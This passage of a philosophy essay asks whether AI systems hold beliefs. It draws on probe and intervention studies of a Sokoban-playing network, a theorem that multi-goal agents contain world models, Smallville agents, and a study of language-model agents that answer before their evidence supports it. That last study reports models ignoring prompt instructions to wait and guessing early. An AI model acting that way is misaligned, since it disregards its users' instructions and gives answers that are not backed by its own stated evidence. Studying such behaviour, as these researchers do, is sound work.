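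The network has three layers, each holding 32 numbers for every square of the board. It updates all these numbers three times before each move and carries them over to the next. It solves more of the difficult levels if the researchers make it stand still for the first few steps. Waiting doesn't change the board, so a policy that only matched boards to moves would gain nothing from it. But the extra updates might be helping a set of learned rules of thumb, so the improvement doesn't prove that the network plans.

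### Reading routes from the network's activity

Bush and colleagues tested whether the 32 numbers for a square carry information about what will happen there later. They fitted a simple formula, called a probe, to examples. The probe chose among five outcomes: the next box to leave the square would go up, down, left or right, or no box would leave it again before the level ended. For each outcome, the probe multiplied each of the 32 numbers by a weight and added up the results, then predicted the outcome with the highest total. A second probe predicted the direction in which the player would next step onto the square.

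The researchers fitted the probes on 3,000 games and tested them on 1,000 others. Because a probe might compute the moves from the visible board instead of reading them from the network, they also fitted probes on the board alone. The scores below are for the four directions in which a box can leave a square. Each score combines the share of the probe's predictions that were right with the share of actual pushes it predicted, and a perfect score is 1.

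| What the probe saw | Score |
|---|---|
| The network's 32 numbers for the square (middle layer) | 0.91 to 0.93 |
| The contents of that square of the board | 0 for three directions, 0.31 for the fourth |
| The contents of that square and its eight neighbours | 0.40 to 0.42 |

The predictions usually join up into routes from boxes to targets, and these routes change while the network is working. In one level, the network's first route took a box down a corridor to the nearest target, which would have blocked the player's way to another box. Over the next few updates, the network switched to a longer route that left the corridor clear. Such examples are only suggestive, because Bush and colleagues chose and designed them by hand. But in 1,000 games where the network had to stand still for five steps, the probes' scores also rose steadily during those steps, as we would expect if the network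 was improving a plan.

They also looked for a plan in the form of a list of the next ten moves. Probes for such a list did only a little better than probes given the board. So the network seems to store its plan as a map of routes and work out each move from it when the time comes.

### Changing the plan

A state can correlate with later behaviour without causing it, so Bush and colleagues changed these states to test whether they were causes. Adding the probe's 32 weights for "no box will leave this square again" to the network's own numbers for a square pushes those numbers towards a state that the probe classifies that way.

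They designed some levels with a short and a long path to the boxes, and others with a short and a long route for pushing a box to a target. Without intervention, the network took the short option. The researchers then added the "never" numbers along the short option and the numbers for the correct direction at the start of the long one. For comparison, they added random numbers of about the same size. The table gives the percentage of levels that the network then solved by the long option.

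| Layer changed | Player's path, probe numbers | Player's path, random numbers | Box's route, probe numbers | Box's route, random numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| Second | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| Third | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

The effect is large for the player's path and smaller for the boxes, especially in the first layer. Random numbers also worked about a third of the time in most cases, perhaps because any disturbance on the short path can make the network avoid it. The 200 levels of each type came from only 25 designs, which the researchers rotated and reflected.

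Another experiment is harder to explain as mere disturbance, because the intervention made the network play better, which damage would not normally do. In these levels, one box stands next to a target at the entrance to a corridor, and another is at the far end. A player that pushes the first box onto its target at once can never reach the second. The network solved none of the 200 levels when it had to move immediately, and most of them when it could stand still first. When the researchers added the numbers for pushing the first box out of the way, the network could solve such levels without standing still first.

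### Is a planned route a belief?

A planned route predicts the network's own behaviour, but it also helps cause the behaviour it predicts. When Bush and colleagues added the network's representation of "the player will never step here" to a square, the player stayed away from that square. In this respect the planned route is more like an intention than a belief, since my belief that the kettle is on doesn't switch it on.

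Success semantics gives the network's planned route a more belief-like content. Pushing a box along a route succeeds if no wall is in the way, the player can get behind the box at every turn, and the other boxes can still reach their targets afterwards. The planned route therefore has the content "this route will work", which can be false, as it was when the network first planned to use the corridor. On this reading, the researchers did not give the network a false belief when they made it take the long path, because that path also worked. Taking it lowered the network's reward by a few hundredths, out of a possible total of about 14.

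The state for a single square comes fairly close to the decoupling that Sterelny requires. When the network forms it, the player may be on the other side of the board and may not act on it for many moves. When the player does act, its moves depend on where it is standing, since it may have to walk round the box first. The state can also affect the routes that the network plans for other boxes. A bacterium's run signal has none of these features.

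But the states serve only one goal. The targets' positions vary between levels, much as a thermostat's setting can vary, and the goal is always to get boxes onto them. A person who saw that a route worked could use that knowledge to solve the level, to give a friend a hint or to ruin the friend's game. Since the network has only ever pursued solutions, nothing distinguishes "this route will work" from "take this route". I think its states are decoupled from particular movements but not from its goal, so they can't combine with different desires.

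A further experiment might change that verdict. Researchers could retrain only the network's last stage for a different goal, such as trapping one box in a corner. If the network learned this quickly, and its states for planned routes still guided its moves, those states would serve both goals.

### A theorem about agents with many goals

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that, under certain assumptions, an agent with enough different goals must contain information about how its world works.

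- The world has a finite number of states, and the probability that a given action leads from one state to another never changes.
- It is possible to get from every state to every other, and there are at least two actions.
- The agent can see the whole state of the world, and never acts at random.
- The agent can receive many different goals. A goal may be a sequence of up to n sub-goals, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between such sequences.
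- For every such goal, the agent's chance of success is at least a fixed fraction, 1 − δ, of the best possible chance.

They conclude that anyone who knows what the agent would do for each goal can estimate the probability that any action leads from one state to another. If the true probability is p, the estimate is wrong by at most √(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))). For a perfect agent and a p of 0.5, the largest possible error is 0.1 when n is 51 and 0.01 when n is 5,001. If the agent does only half as well as it could, the largest possible error when n is 51 rises to 0.14.

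The mouse on the icy floor illustrates the proof. It ends up where it meant to go with probability 0.75, but suppose we don't know this. We ask the mouse to try to move right from the middle square 20 times, returning there before each attempt, and offer it two goals. The first is to end up on the right at most r times, and the second is to end up there more than r times. A perfect mouse pursues the more likely goal. If r is 14, the chances are 38% and 62%, so it pursues the second. If r is 15, they are 59% and 41%, so it pursues the first. Because it switches at 15, we can work out that the probability lies between about 0.72 and 0.77, and more attempts would narrow the range.

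The theorem doesn't apply to agents that pursue only immediate goals. Richens and colleagues prove that no procedure could extract even rough probabilities from the behaviour of an agent that is best only at getting what it wants with its next action. A mouse that wants to be on the right-hand square after one move needs to know only that trying to go right is its best chance, and it would do the same if the probability of success were 0.55. The theorem also doesn't apply to a system with a single goal, such as MENACE or the CoinRun agent, however many steps it takes to reach that goal.

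The assumptions are strong, but the result may hold without all of them. In an experiment with a random world of 20 states and 5 actions, the agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the last assumption. The researchers still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, and the error fell as the agents learned to handle longer sequences. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random, although the estimates are then less accurate.

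### What the theorem does for flexibility

Like Wentworth's result about regulators, the theorem gives flexibility a better claim to be the cut-off, because it explains why flexibility should matter. Any agent that can achieve a wide enough range of goals must carry information about the world that doesn't depend on which goal it has, whether the agent evolved, learned or was manufactured. A door-stop, which can satisfy the good regulator theorem, could not satisfy this one. The theorem also fits success semantics well, since someone who gets what she wants, whatever that is, must be mostly right about what her actions do.

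The theorem assumes that an agent can get from any state to any other. That is false in Sokoban, because a box pushed into a corner stays there, and it is false for any animal that can die. So the theorem doesn't strictly cover the Sokoban network or us. The network also falls outside it because it has only one goal. A similar result may well hold in worlds with irreversible changes, but it would need a separate proof.

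A more basic limit is that the theorem concerns an agent's policy, which is what the agent would do in each situation for each goal. An enormous table could list all of this for the mouse on the ice. We could work out from the table how slippery the floor is, but no entry is about the floor. If the ice melted, a mouse that believed the floor was icy could change that one belief, and would then act differently whenever it had to cross the floor. With the table, someone would have to rewrite thousands of entries one by one. So the table contains no state to which Whyte's formula could assign a content.

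Richens and colleagues say their theorem doesn't show what the agent knows or that it uses the model to plan. No real system could store such a table for a rich world, so an agent with many goals will almost certainly have to reuse information, as Carruthers argued about bees. But this argument is about efficiency and isn't part of the theorem.

The theorem also recovers the actual probabilities rather than the agent's estimates of them. If we assume instead that the agent acts well by the standards of its own model, the same procedure recovers that model, even if it is false. But that assumption presupposes that the agent has a model.

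One might therefore prefer to look for the state directly, as Bush and colleagues did. Richens and colleagues object that this method can be circular, because expecting an agent's behaviour to change consistently when we alter its states already assumes that it has a model. I think this objection is too strong for the Sokoban experiments. Adding the probe's numbers might have had no more effect than adding random ones, so the researchers discovered, rather than assumed, that the states guide the player.

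### Agents that write down what they believe

Beliefs seem easier to find in agents built on language models, because these agents can write them down. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss a 2023 simulation in which such agents live in a virtual town called Smallville. A program records each agent's observations as sentences in a memory file. It later gives the important ones back to the language model, which uses them to plan the agent's day. One agent, whose goal was to plan a Valentine's Day party, invited the other residents and asked what they would like to do there.

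Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest that such an agent believes something when its memory contains a sentence stating it, and desires something when its memory contains a sentence saying that the agent desires it. This is plausible only if the agent acts on what is in its memory. Similarly, a diary full of true sentences doesn't make its owner believe them if she never consults it and doesn't act on what it says.

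Sin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs*, measured how often this happens. In one of their tasks, a red cylinder is under one of four cups. The agent lifts cups one at a time and can give its answer at any point. Before each action, it writes a line listing the answers it still considers possible, such as "Possible: cups 2, 4". The researchers tested three small open Qwen models, which accept both images and text, on three sets of tasks. In most of the tasks, a simulator calculated the exact probability of each answer given what the agent had seen. The researchers counted the evidence as sufficient once one answer had a probability of at least 0.95.

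The prompts told the models to answer only when the evidence identified the answer, but they often answered much sooner. Sin and colleagues then trained them with a reward that depended on the evidence. With two cups left, an agent received almost no penalty for lifting another but a large penalty for naming a cup, even if it happened to be right. Training with a reward for correct answers, which gives a lucky guess the same score as an answer that the evidence supports, made the models slightly worse on average.

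| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Turns on which the agent answered, out of those with insufficient evidence and several answers on its line | 3 to 68% | 0.1 to 2.2% |
| Answers given with several answers on the line, tabletop tasks such as the cups | 23 to 59% | 6 to 30% |
| The same, simulated kitchen tasks | 27 to 46% | 20 to 24% |
| The same, visual puzzles | 57 to 91% | 0.3 to 3.3% |

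The ranges cover the different models and, in the first row, the different sets of tasks. The last figure excludes puzzles in which the trained agent had run out of moves and had to answer. When the line named a single answer and the agent then answered, the two answers matched at least 96% of the time, both before and after training. So most mismatches between the line and the action were about when to answer, not which answer to give.

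The reward never depended on the line, and the lines didn't become consistently more accurate. On the training tasks, one model went from listing exactly the right possibilities on 48% of turns to 60%, while another fell from 47% to 41%. Yet all three models gave more correct answers on every set of tasks, by an average of 17 percentage points, because they kept looking for longer.

### The written belief or the acted one?

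Suppose an untrained agent writes "Possible: cups 2, 4" and then answers "cup 4". The answer succeeds if and only if the cylinder is under cup 4, so by Ramsey's formula the content of the agent's action is that the cylinder is under cup 4. The agent wrote only that it is under one of two cups. These contents differ but don't conflict, because someone who thinks both cups are possible can still guess. It is therefore slightly unfair to describe the agents as acting "against their own beliefs".

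But if the agent was guessing, we need to explain why it didn't lift another cup. Perhaps it wanted to be right and believed that the cylinder was under cup 4. Or perhaps it believed what it wrote and wanted to finish quickly. We can't tell which from its behaviour alone, as with the woman who might want water or petrol. The prompt told the agent to wait for sufficient evidence, but that doesn't guarantee that it wanted to. We could learn more by letting the agent name two cups for a slightly smaller reward. An agent that was sure of cup 4 should still name only that cup, while an agent that thought two cups were possible and was only in a hurry should name both.

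It is also unclear whether the line causes anything. The model writes out some reasoning, then the line, then the action, so the line and the action could agree because both come from the reasoning. An experimenter could test this with the method from the Sokoban study, by changing the line from "cups 2, 4" to "cup 2". If the agent then answered "cup 2", the line would be a cause of the action, and Whyte's formula could apply to it. If the action stayed the same, the line would be more like a commentary, and its content would come from what the words mean in English, which success semantics can't explain without an additional account of language.

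The effect of training is a problem for the view that the line's content depends entirely on what the agent does with it. Before training, some models that wrote "cups 2, 4" then answered more than half the time. After training, they almost always kept looking. It is more natural to say that the agent learned to act on the line than that the line's meaning changed. A defender of success semantics can agree, because Whyte's formula includes actions that the agent *would* perform if it acted on the belief. But we know that lifting another cup is how to act on this line because we can read it. Someone who knew no English and had watched only the untrained agent might not be able to work that out.

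Once an agent acts on the lines it writes, those lines can explain its failures. In the tabletop tasks, when a trained agent's final line gave a single answer, that answer was right only 57% of the time. When these agents answered wrongly despite sufficient evidence, their lines had already ruled out the correct answer in 85 to 97% of cases. The agents had misread what they saw, written down something false and acted on it. This fits Papineau's pattern of explanation and is a better case than the thermostat with a candle under it, because the same line can make the agent lift a cup on one turn and name a cup on another.

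The lines may not be all that guides the agents, though. In the training tasks, when one trained model's line named a single answer, the model answered on 66% of turns if the evidence also left only one, but on only 32% if the evidence still allowed several. This gap could mean that the model had a second, more accurate belief that it didn't write down. But it may only reflect differences between games, since the agents rarely answer at all in some of them, and in the tabletop tasks the three trained models together answered on just under 79% of turns in both situations. To show that there was an unwritten belief, researchers would have to find it inside the network and change it.
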